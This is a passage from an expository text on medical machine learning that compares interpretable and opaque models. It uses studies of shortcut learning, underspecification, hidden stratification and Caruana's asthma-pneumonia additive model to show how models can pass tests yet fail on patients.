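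A broader comparison comes from Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, a study from September 2026 whose main subject is post hoc explanations. They trained four kinds of opaque model and two simpler ones on public data sets. Eight of these were classification problems, including breast cancer, diabetes and heart disease; the others concerned matters such as wine quality and spam. The average AUCs were as follows:

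| Model | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Opaque models (average of four kinds) | 0.917 |
| Additive model (a sum of one-feature curves) | 0.900 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |

The additive model would correctly order 17 fewer of every 1,000 pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. That is a small loss, but it could be larger in practice, because a hospital would use the best opaque model for its own data rather than an average of four. The loss could also be smaller or zero in medicine, because five of the eight problems had nothing to do with patients. Only one of the four kinds of opaque model was a neural network.

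Selbæk and Hammer attribute the gap to interactions, effects that depend on two or more features together. Suppose a drug is slightly risky for most patients but very dangerous for those with kidney disease. An additive model gives the drug and kidney disease separate contributions and sums them, so it can't include a further penalty for the combination. Engineers can fix this by adding a term for that pair of features, which a doctor can still read as a small table or a coloured grid. The model stays readable with a few such terms, but not with hundreds.

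### Can a network for images be readable?

For images, Rudin proposes changing the network so that a person can understand part of its calculation. She and her colleagues did this in prototype networks, which compare parts of an image with parts of training images. The early layers are those of an ordinary deep network and turn each region of the image into a list of numbers. A prototype layer then measures how similar each region is to stored examples, called prototypes, that were selected during training. The score for each class is a weighted sum of these similarities.

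In Rudin's example, the network classifies a photograph as a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows in the training set. A heat map shows which part of the photograph matched each prototype. Unlike a post hoc explanation, these comparisons produce the network's answer. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the opaque networks her colleagues built them from, but harder to train.

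In 2021 Alina Barnett, Rudin and colleagues applied the idea to mammograms. Their network classifies the edge of a lump in the breast. Radiologists also examine this edge, because a spiky one suggests cancer and a smooth, well-defined one is more reassuring. The network compares the edge with prototypes of each type, then estimates whether the lump is malignant. Radiologists marked the relevant areas on some of the training images so that the network would learn from the lump rather than the healthy tissue around it. Barnett and colleagues found that it classified edges no less accurately than an opaque network trained on the same images. Because the edge is only one of the signs radiologists use, this result is narrower than equal accuracy in detecting cancer.

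Suppose such a network gives a lump a similarity of 0.9 to a spiky prototype with a weight of 2, and a similarity of 0.2 to a smooth prototype with a weight of −1. The total is 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6. A radiologist can check every step of that sum, and she can also object that the lump doesn't resemble the spiky prototype at all.

But she can't check where the 0.9 came from. The early layers produced it from the two lists of numbers, and these are as opaque as in any other deep network. Both edges may look spiky to her while the network is responding to something else they share, such as brightness or the texture a particular scanner leaves in its images. In Lipton's terms, only the last step is decomposable. A prototype network is therefore not an interpretable model in the sense used here, but it gives the doctor more to examine than a heat map added to an ordinary network, and it may be the best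 option for scans.

### New models for tables

Most of the evidence that interpretable models match opaque ones on tabular data predates foundation models for tables, which are also opaque. A foundation model is a network that developers train on large and varied data before anyone applies it to a particular task. A hospital can use one such model, TabPFN, without training the network on its own patients. The hospital supplies those patients' records and diagnoses along with the new patient's record, and the network returns a prediction.

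*A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) reports that a study in Nature found that the second version of TabPFN outperformed all previous methods on data sets of up to 10,000 rows. Many medical data sets are that size or smaller. The third version accepts up to a million rows. Rudin made her claim before these models existed, so an interpretable model that tied with the best opaque model of 2018 may not tie with today's. However, a better average across many data sets doesn't show how large the gap would be for one hospital's patients, and some gaps may be too small to matter.

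*Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a new way to build readable models. It uses a large language model, a network that generates text and computer code, to write diagnostic rules. The researchers first give the language model statistical summaries of the training data and medical background on each variable, including suggested thresholds. The language model then writes a short program, for example one that combines "age 65 or over" with "systolic blood pressure below 90". It revises the program in small steps, using the cases the rules got wrong. The software keeps each valid version, so people can trace how the rules changed.

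The language model is opaque, but only the rules make the final predictions, and a doctor can read them. Xu and colleagues tested the method on medical data, including British health records and data from intensive-care patients. They report performance comparable to the leading methods, with the clearest advantages when there were few patients or the disease was rare. Comparable performance could still be slightly worse, and other groups would need to repeat the comparison before a hospital relied on it. The rules would also have to stay short enough for a doctor to review.

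### For which medical data is the tie realistic?

An interpretable model is most likely to match a deep network when the data are a table with a moderate number of columns that doctors understand, such as age, laboratory results and examination findings. In the comparisons above where the interpretable model did worse on such data, its AUC was 0.02 to 0.03 lower, and engineers may recover some of that by adding terms for a few pairs of features. The gap is likely to be larger if the disease depends on complicated combinations of features and there are enough patients for a network to learn them.

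The answer is less clear for long electronic records. A regression can match a deep network on them, as one did in the British study, but that regression had far too many inputs for a doctor to review. To match the network with a model a doctor could check, engineers would have to shorten the regression drastically without increasing its error.

For raw scans and recordings, a fully readable model that starts from pixels or electrical measurements is unlikely to match a deep network. A readable model can compete if people first turn the raw data into findings, as neurologists do for the 2HELPS2B seizure score. The score's accuracy then depends on who supplies the findings. If specialists read the recordings for the test but less experienced staff read them at night, the score could be wrong more than 5% of the time in use. The hospital should therefore run the test with the staff who will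 do the reading, and count their mistakes as part of the interpretable model's error.

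## How can a model pass its test and still fail on patients?

Even with experienced staff, a model may do worse in use than in its test because of what it learned. It may rely on something that accompanies the disease only in the hospital's old records, or it may work well for most patients and badly for a few. Training may also have arbitrarily produced one of many models that would all have passed the same test. In each case, the test error can be correctly measured at 5%, because the test patients come from the same records as the training patients.

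### How a shortcut lowers the test error

Suppose the hospital's network diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. Staff X-ray the sickest patients in bed with a portable machine. In the test set, 150 of the 200 ill patients had a portable X-ray, but only 50 of the 1,800 healthy ones did. A network that flagged every portable X-ray and no others, whatever the lungs looked like, would miss 50 ill patients and raise 50 false alarms. Its test error would be 5%, its sensitivity 75% and its specificity 97%, and a model that recognised the disease could have the same scores.

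The type of X-ray machine is a shortcut here, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the collected data for reasons unrelated to the disease. Training keeps any feature that reduces errors, and the data contains nothing to distinguish medical features from those that merely reflect hospital routine. The test can't expose the shortcut because portable X-rays coincide with illness as often in the test records as in the training records.

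If the hospital started using portable machines for everyone, this network would flag all of the next 2,000 patients and be wrong about 1,800 of them. If the hospital stopped using them, the network would flag no one and miss every ill patient.

Real networks are unlikely to be this crude. They can combine shortcuts with genuine signs of disease, which makes the shortcuts harder to notice.

### Networks that recognised the hospital

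*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) looked for this problem in 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. Pneumonia was more common in the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York (34.2%) than in those from the National Institutes of Health (1.2%) or an Indiana hospital network (1.0%). Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff used for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department.

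The researchers trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH together, then tested it on new X-rays:

| Source of the test X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did much better on the combined test set than on either half of it. This is possible because the AUC measures how often a model ranks an ill patient above a healthy one. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. If a model ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH X-ray, it gets 0.91 × 0.80, or 73%, of the pairs right. In another 25%, both X-rays come from the same hospital, and these ties count as half. A model that used only the hospital would therefore have an AUC of about 0.86 on the combined set, but 0.5, the same as chance, within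 a single hospital. Zech and colleagues calculated the combined figure for their test set and got 0.861.

The researchers also trained a separate network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture to show left and right. Covering the marker would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

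A network that can recognise the hospital might not use that information to predict pneumonia. To test whether it does, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in every group but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
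|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When knowing the hospital didn't help predict pneumonia, the network did equally well on familiar and unfamiliar hospitals. The more the hospital helped predict pneumonia, the better the network did on the ordinary test, but none of this improvement carried over to Indiana. Someone who chose among the five networks by their ordinary test results would have picked the one with the lowest AUC in Indiana. The exact order in Indiana is uncertain because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the gap between the last two columns is statistically significant in all four unbalanced groups.

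Networks do not always perform worse at a new hospital. Zech and colleagues also trained networks on data from one hospital at a time, and these did about as well in Indiana as on new patients from the hospital where they were trained. Overall, performance was significantly worse at outside hospitals in three of five comparisons.

Collecting all the data at one hospital doesn't rule out shortcuts either. Another network correctly identified whether X-rays came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department in all 6,254 cases. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could use the department to help predict it. The two departments had machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency X-rays with black and white reversed. The researchers discovered this only when they looked through the images.

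### Surgical ink

Surgeons often mark a suspicious patch of skin with violet ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) describes how this ink affected a network that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The network was approved for sale in Europe as a medical device, and its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 images. The researchers photographed 130 skin lesions, 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, before and after drawing on the surrounding skin. They then cropped the marked photographs to remove the ink.

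| Photographs | Melanomas missed (of 23) | Moles wrongly flagged (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 1 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 0 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 0 | 3 | 0.993 |

Because the lesions were the same each time, differences between patients can't explain the extra 41 false alarms. The network also raised fewer false alarms on the cropped photographs than on the ones that never had ink, so something else around the lesions may also have caused false alarms. The experiment is less informative about missed cancers because it included only 23 melanomas, and the network found 22 of them even without ink.

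The researchers suspect that many of the melanomas in the training images had ink around them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, explain why using the ink would improve a network's score. A doctor who marks a lesion may know things that the photograph doesn't show, such as how fast it has grown. The ink therefore adds real information, and a model has to use it to reach the lowest possible test error. But the hospital wants to use the network before a doctor has decided which lesions to mark. So the wrong model does better on the test, and a larger test set from the same records would make its advantage even clearer.

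### COVID-19 networks and their test hospitals

The COVID-19 pandemic created an extreme version of the problem. Researchers needed X-rays of infected patients quickly, so they often took them from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. Any systematic difference between the sources then predicted the disease perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) calls this near worst-case confounding. Janizek told the University of Washington's computer science school, the Allen School (2021), that a system can then learn to recognise datasets instead of disease.

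DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a system. Their X-rays of infected patients came from an online collection of 408 images, most of them cropped from scientific publications, and their X-rays of uninfected patients came from the NIH. The network's AUC was 0.992 on held-out X-rays from these sources but 0.76 on X-rays from Spain. Since 0.5 is chance, about half of its advantage over guessing had disappeared. The researchers then trained on the Spanish X-rays, expecting fewer shortcuts because the infected and uninfected patients came from the same region. The AUC still fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when they tested the network on the first set of X-rays.

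Performance could fall for reasons other than shortcuts. For example, published X-rays may show unusually clear cases of the disease. To check this, DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish patient as infected only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on the X-ray, and the gap in performance remained. They also tested one suspected shortcut by swapping the left-right markers on an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays. For the infected patient, the network's odds of COVID-19 fell from about 22,000:1 to about 80:1. Swapping random patches of the same size generally had much less effect. The network would still have called this patient infected, so the marker was only part of what it used.

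A test at a second hospital can overstate how well a network recognises a disease. If men are more likely than women to be infected at both hospitals, and the network can tell a patient's sex from the X-ray, knowing the sex will help it predict infection at both. Part of its performance at the second hospital will then come from recognising men.

### Equal in the test, different elsewhere

In the surgical ink example, a model that looked only at the lesion would have had a higher test error than one that also used the ink. In other cases, a model that used only medical signs would do just as well on the test, but nothing in training favors it. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. When the Rashomon set is large, training can return many models that have equal test error but behave differently outside the test, and arbitrary details determine which one the hospital gets.

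*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives the example of photographs in which cars are always in cities and birds always in natural surroundings. A model can identify the birds by their shape or by the background, and both methods give the right answers. Only a photograph of a bird in a street would show which method the model uses. Teney and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions about the task, we can't use test results from the original source to identify the model that will work elsewhere.

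Even a model with two adjustable numbers can have this problem. D'Amour and colleagues use a standard model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate at which an infectious person infects others and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of

β − 1/D

Suppose the early records show a growth rate of 0.2 per day. Both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1 fit this rate. Each infected person initially infects β × D others, which is 3 with the first pair of values and 1.2 with the second. The model's equations imply that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair, and about 1.5% with the second. Testing the model on early days held out of training would not show which pair is right, because both predict those days equally well.

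In the simulation by D'Amour and colleagues, the forecast depended on which value of D the fitting algorithm happened to start from. Epidemiologists avoid this problem by using other evidence, such as how long patients carry the virus. Someone who knows that people stay infectious for about 10 days can reject the second version, even though it fits the data perfectly.

Models with many weights can fit the same data in far more ways than models with few. D'Amour and colleagues analysed simple one-layer networks that differed only in random choices made before training. The networks had practically the same error in an ordinary test. Yet for any one of them, the researchers could construct a small shift in the inputs that roughly tripled its error and left another network's error almost unchanged. The ordinary test did not show which shifts would harm which network.

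### Ten networks and a new camera

Before training, engineers usually set at least some of a network's weights to random numbers. A number called the random seed determines those numbers. The seed has no medical meaning, and developers would not normally tell a hospital which one they used.

D'Amour and colleagues used this to study a network that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They took a network already trained on ordinary photographs and trained it further on retinal images from the United States and India. They repeated the second stage 10 times, changing only the random numbers at its start. The training images came from four types of camera, and the researchers kept images from a fifth type for a separate test.

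The 10 networks' AUCs varied more on the fifth camera than in the standard test. The new camera had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test, and AUCs vary more by chance on a smaller set. The researchers allowed for this and found that a difference in spread this large would still arise by chance only about 7 times in 1,000 (p = 0.007). They also compared two of the networks in more detail and found that their calibration was nearly identical on each of the familiar cameras but clearly different on the new one.

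Some of the 10 networks did better than others on the new camera, but a buyer could not tell which from the standard test. If the hospital replaces its cameras and flags patients above a predicted risk of 9%, two networks that seemed interchangeable could flag quite different numbers of patients.

The same researchers found weaker evidence in a network for diagnosing skin conditions. They trained 10 versions and compared their accuracy on patients with different skin types, using a standard scale that runs from very light to very dark. For each type, they asked whether the versions differed more than they would on a random group of the same size:

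| Skin type | Patients | Probability of so much variation by luck |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only type IV stands out, and D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory. If the four comparisons were independent, there would be about an 11% chance of at least one having a probability of 0.03 or less by luck. The table justifies examining skin type in a larger study, but it doesn't establish that the choice of seed matters for these patients.

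### Kidney networks that relied on hospital routine

In their third medical experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained neural networks to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. Doctors diagnose it from the level of creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The experiment used records from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

Such records contain information about the hospital as well as the patient. Staff usually measure creatinine in the morning, along with many other routine blood tests. If they are worried about a patient, they may measure it again at other times, with fewer other tests. A network can therefore learn that a patient is at risk from the fact that a few tests were ordered at three in the morning, whatever the results are, and this will stop working if the hospital changes its routine.

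The researchers trained 15 networks, using three designs with five random seeds each. On a measure that combines the share of episodes a network catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, all 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6. The researchers then altered the test records by moving each patient's whole record to a different time of day and removing the blood tests that were not directly relevant to kidney injury.

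After these changes the networks did worse on average, and their scores were further apart. One network was far more sensitive to the changes than another with the same design but a different seed. The changes pushed many predictions across the alarm cut-off, mostly for different patients or at different times in the two networks. In a real hospital, this would mean late or missed warnings, and which patients suffered would depend partly on the seed.

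The alterations were an imperfect test of whether the networks relied on hospital routine. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that kidney function varies over the day and that the other blood tests contain some medical information. A network could reasonably react a little to both changes. It is harder to find a medical reason why two networks with the same design and training data should react so differently.

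In a preliminary experiment, a network trained without the time of day did just as well in the ordinary test, so the other networks had used the time without needing it. A hospital may therefore be able to remove a harmful shortcut like this one without raising the test error. Removing the surgical ink shortcut would probably raise the error, and the hospital would have to accept that to get a better model.

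### Patients hidden in the average

A model can also do badly on a particular group of patients even when the hospital, camera and routine stay the same. Suppose that 40 of the 2,000 test patients belong to a group for whom the network is wrong 60% of the time, which accounts for 24 errors. The other 76 errors are spread over 1,960 patients, an error of 3.9%. The total is still 100 errors, or 5%, so a doctor couldn't tell from the test error alone that a coin toss would be more accurate for the group of 40.

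Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, who studied this problem in medical imaging in 2020, call it hidden stratification. The groups, or strata, are hidden because the records don't label them. A dataset may use the single label "pneumonia" for every kind of pneumonia, or "cancer" for both an obvious tumour and an easily missed one.

Shortcuts can create such groups. Zech and colleagues discuss pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. In many of the NIH's X-rays of collapsed lungs, the patient already has the tube. A network may learn to detect the tube, which is much easier to see than the collapse.

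Suppose the 200 ill patients in the test set have collapsed lungs, and the 40 patients above are the ones without a tube. The network misses 24 of them and 26 of the 160 with a tube, so its overall sensitivity is 75%. The hospital then installs it in the emergency department, where nobody has a tube yet. If 200 of the next 2,000 patients have a collapsed lung, the network will miss about 120, and its sensitivity will be 40%. If it still raises 50 false alarms, its error will rise only from 5% to 8.5%. A hospital that monitored only the error might consider this a modest decline in performance.

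Because treatment with tubes is common practice, the network could also pass a test at another hospital. Zech and colleagues make this point about shortcuts that reflect ordinary medical care. The patients who matter most to the emergency department would be just as rare in that hospital's records.

Once someone labels the group, the problem is easy to see, even with only 40 patients. The 95% margin on a 60% error is about 15 points, so the group's true error is almost certainly far above the average. It is harder to know which group to label. A computer could search every combination of age, sex and medical history, but some small groups will look bad by chance. If analysts divided the 2,000 patients into 400 groups of five, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that some group had at least three errors, even if the model were equally reliable for everybody. A doctor who knows how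 the disease is treated can suggest groups worth checking before anyone looks at the errors.

### Do newer networks still have these problems?

All the experiments above used networks that are now more than five years old. Many developers now start from a foundation model. They can reasonably expect better results, because a network that has seen images from hundreds of cameras is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of four cameras.

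D'Amour and colleagues tested an early version of this idea on ordinary photographs. They took a large network that had already learned from about 300 million images and trained 30 versions of it further, each with different random choices. The versions averaged 86.2% accuracy, against 75.9% for a smaller network without the earlier training, and were also much more accurate on blurred or otherwise degraded photographs. But the extra data didn't make the versions interchangeable. Their accuracy typically varied by 0.1 percentage points on the standard test and by 1.9 points when the researchers drastically changed the contrast.

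*Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) examined a conventional COVID-19 network at a single institution. The network's AUC was 0.76 on patients from February 2020 to February 2021, but only 0.67 on a second set collected between March 2020 and January 2022. A change of hospital can't explain this gap. The two AUCs alone are not enough to identify the cause, which could be a shortcut or a change in the patients and the disease.

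None of these results comes from a medical foundation model released in 2025 or 2026, so they can't show how often current ones fail. But the same failures can still occur when a hospital trains a foundation model further on its own X-rays. Pneumonia will still be more common in the X-rays taken on portable machines, so using the machine as a clue will still lower the test error. Teney and colleagues argue that models often can't learn which clues are legitimate from more data and larger networks alone. The hospital would need evidence about the particular model it intended to use, gathered after that further training.

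### Are simple models any safer?

A readable model can contain a shortcut just as an opaque one can. A scoring table might give two points for a portable X-ray or one point for a blood test at night, and both items would lower its test error if they were associated with illness in the training records. The best-known example is a readable pneumonia model in which asthma seemed to protect patients. DeGrave and colleagues also tried simpler models, including a logistic regression, on their COVID-19 X-rays, and the gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals was no smaller.

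But that regression worked directly on X-ray images, so people couldn't readily interpret it despite its simple form. A short table has fewer ways to go wrong like this. If its inputs are six findings that a doctor chose in advance, it can't use the corner of an image or a manufacturer's colour scheme. The people who supply the findings can still introduce shortcuts. For example, a radiologist who knows that a patient came from intensive care may be quicker to report a shadow on the lung.

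Underspecification affects simple models too, as the two-number epidemic model shows. D'Amour and colleagues also found it in real data, in linear scores that predict the pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. People inherit many neighbouring genetic variants together, so replacing one variant with another in a score hardly affects its accuracy. The researchers built 1,000 scores using different variants from each cluster of near-duplicates. On held-out British participants, the scores were about equally accurate. On participants they classed as non-British, accuracy varied much more widely, and a score's rank in the British test barely predicted its rank in the other group (the correlation was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). Scores based on a popular rule for choosing variants did no better than the other scores in the second group.

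The same thing can happen to a table with a handful of items. Creatinine and urea both rise when the kidneys fail, so in one hospital's records a table might work equally well with either. But urea also rises when a patient is dehydrated or bleeding into the stomach. On a ward with many such patients, the table with urea would raise more false alarms, even though both tables did equally well in the test. Data from thousands of patients may determine the points for each of six items quite precisely without showing which six items to use.

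Simple models may do worse than deep networks on hidden subgroups. Additive models can miss interactions, and a six-item table cannot identify a rare form of the disease that causes none of the six findings. A deep network could learn such exceptions if the training records contained enough examples. A doctor reading the table sees only the six items, so she will notice this failure only if she thinks of patients who have the disease but none of the six findings.

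## What can a doctor find by reading a model?

In the mid-1990s a team of American researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the rest at home. Rich Caruana, then a graduate student, trained the most accurate model, a neural network. The team decided not to use it on patients because of something they had read in another model.

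*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the network had an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, against 0.77 for logistic regression. On another set, its lead was only about 0.02. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, a later paper from the project, tested 11 models on 686 patients, and a network again did best.

The team was also trying an algorithm that generates if-then rules. The rules were less accurate than the network, but anyone could read them. According to Caruana's 2017 talk to the AAAS, one rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

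At the next meeting the computer scientists asked the project's doctors about it. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. This worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would send asthmatics home without the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

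### Why the team rejected the network

The network was trained on the same kind of records, so the team assumed it had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew they could try to repair it by deleting the asthma column, retraining the network without asthmatics, or relabelling every asthmatic in the training data as a death.

Caruana and colleagues worried about patterns they hadn't found, and gave pregnancy as an example. If hospitals also treated pregnant women with pneumonia very aggressively, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, and no one would have known to look for it. The team used logistic regression instead, despite its lower AUC. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight, which they could set to zero or make positive.

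The hospital whose two models have the same test error has an easier choice than this team, which had to give up accuracy to get a model it could read.

### A model made of curves

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues went back to some of the project's data with a generalised additive model, or GAM. This is the sum of one-feature curves described earlier, and they added terms for some pairs of features:

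log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the predicted probability of death, and p/(1 − p) is the odds. The constant β₀ sets the average risk. Each curve fⱼ gives the contribution of one feature, such as age, and each grid fᵢⱼ gives the extra contribution of a pair of features, such as age and cancer. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no grids.

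The algorithm fits the curves first. It then ranks all possible pairs by how much of the remaining error they explain, and adds the best ones as long as they improve predictions on data kept out of the fitting. The pneumonia model used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of its 46 features, so a doctor would have 56 terms to look at.

The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. Caruana and colleagues trained the models on 9,847 of them and tested them on the other 4,352:

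| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 0.846 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |

The differences are small, so these results are better evidence that the readable model did as well as the others than that it was the best. The old network isn't in the table, but it beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, which would put it level with the additive model.

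### Changing the asthma term

The additive model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk. A patient either has asthma or doesn't, so a single weight can express the effect. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the weight is −0.3, and take a patient who is average in every other respect. The average risk of 10.86% corresponds to odds of 0.1086/0.8914, or 0.122. Adding a weight w to the log odds multiplies the odds by eʷ:

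| Asthma weight | Odds multiplied by | New odds | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 (as learned) | 0.74 | 0.090 | 8.3% |
| 0 (effect removed) | 1 | 0.122 | 10.9% |
| +0.3 (effect reversed) | 1.35 | 0.164 | 14.1% |

If the hospital admits everyone with a predicted risk above 9%, it will send this patient home using the model as learned but admit them using either edited version.

The doctor can be fairly confident that −0.3 is wrong for this purpose, but she can't learn from the records what the weight should be. The original study of these patients, *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), included only people treated in hospital, so there are no data on what happens to asthmatics who stay at home. In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), Wang, Kale and colleagues edited the pneumonia model with a physician and set the asthma effect to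 zero. They call this a conservative choice, since asthmatics may well have a higher risk than average.

Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, recommends keeping suspect features such as asthma during training and editing their effects afterwards. If the asthma column is deleted before training, the model can recover much of the same information from other features in the pneumonia records, such as wheezing and chronic lung disease. It might then give wheezing patients a lower risk, which a doctor would find harder to recognise and correct. Each feature's curve averages zero over the training patients, so removing one after training doesn't shift the model's overall level of risk.

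He also warns that part of a feature's effect can move from its own curve into the grid for a pair of features without changing any prediction, much as 10x can also be written as 5x + 5x. A doctor who sets the asthma curve to zero must therefore also check every grid that includes asthma, because some of the effect may remain there.

*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests another repair, which is to add a feature closely related to asthma, such as the care a patient received, and retrain the model. The model could then attribute the good outcomes to the care, and asthma itself would probably raise the predicted risk. This requires records of the care and some asthmatics who received less of it. In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana describes a hospital that gives aspirin to every patient with a certain heart disease. That hospital's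 records cannot show the risk without aspirin, no matter how many it collects.

### Why the test rewards the mistake

Unlike a data-entry mistake, the asthma pattern was true, and a model that used it predicted deaths better. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, argues that the fault lay in what the model was trained to predict. The labels recorded who died under the care each patient actually received, but doctors deciding on admission needed to know who would be likely to die if everyone received the same care.

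In Tal's simplified picture, a patient's features, such as asthma, affect survival both directly, through the body, and indirectly, by changing the treatment. A model trained on actual deaths learns the two effects combined, but the doctor wants only the direct effect. The test labels also combine them, so the test overestimates how accurate the model is for the doctor's purpose.

The illustrative weights show how large the distortion could be. If 100 asthmatics are average in every other way and have a death rate of 8% under intensive treatment, the unedited model predicts a risk of 8.3% for each of them, flags nobody, and makes 8 errors on the test. With the asthma weight set to zero, the model predicts 10.9%, flags all 100, and makes 92 errors. The unedited model still does better if a missed death counts as much as 10 false alarms, with a total of 80 against 92. But if 20 of the 100 would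 have died at home, following the unedited model would cause 12 more deaths, and it would still score better on the test.

In a real model the other features would spread these patients over a range of risks, so fewer of them would cross the cut-off. One edit by Wang and colleagues gives an idea of how much accuracy an edit might lose in practice. The model's predicted risk fell sharply for patients over 100, so Wang and colleagues raised it to the level for slightly younger patients. This affected 28 of the 5,000 patients they were using to monitor the model. It turned two correct predictions of survival into false alarms, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004.

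A correction of this kind can make a model safer to use even if it increases the model's test errors. If the doctor removed a pattern like the asthma one before the final count, her model tied with the network at 100 errors without the help of a pattern that the network may still use.

Whether the pattern is a fault depends on what the model is used for. Caruana points out that an insurance company setting aside money for future claims should leave it in. The company wants to know how many asthmatics will die given the care they get, and the unedited model predicts this better. So a doctor can certify a model as correct only for a particular use. If the hospital later used its approved admission model to plan budgets, the doctor's corrections could make the forecasts worse.

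As with the chest tubes, testing at a second hospital might not expose the problem, since doctors elsewhere also treat asthmatics urgently. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* found a similar pattern in intensive-care patients with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Within 28 days, 21.6% of the 125 patients with stable asthma had died, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. Doctors treating asthmatics earlier, or admitting them when they were less ill, could explain the difference. In either case, a model trained on these patients would predict a lower risk of death for those with asthma.

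### What else the curves showed

The additive model also contained several oddities that the project had missed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues could offer only probable explanations for them:

| What the model had learned | Probable explanation |
|---|---|
| Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower the risk | These patients get care earlier and more intensively, as asthmatics do |
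| The risk jumps at about age 67 | Retirement may change people's activity, insurance and access to care |
| The risk falls above age 100 | There are very few such patients, or they are unusually robust |
| A heart rate of 0 is common and harmless | Staff recorded normal rates as 0, so no patient has a rate between 40 and 120 |

The first row supports the team's decision in the 1990s. They had feared that the data contained more patterns like asthma, and it did.

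The earlier logistic regression could not have shown the fall above age 100, which a doctor would have wanted to see, because medical experts had divided age into bands before training and the last band was "89 and over". Using the experts' bands for the continuous features also lowered the additive model's AUC by about 0.01.

In these cases, doctors mainly explain and decide. Caruana remarks that nobody needs medical training to be surprised by the asthma rule. Doctors were needed to explain why it might be true, and therefore why it would be dangerous. Explaining the heart-rate curve instead required knowledge of how staff fill in records.

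### Edits and values

Some edits do much more than remove an obvious mistake. Wang and colleagues describe a physician's changes to an additive model, built from the records of 26,564 children, that predicts whether a child needs treatment for sepsis. The predicted risk dipped slightly for temperatures between 103 and 104°F (about 39.4 to 40°C). The physician knew of no bodily reason for the dip and suspected that doctors had been waiting to see whether the fever responded to medicine. The physician therefore flattened the dip so that the model wouldn't underestimate these children's risk.

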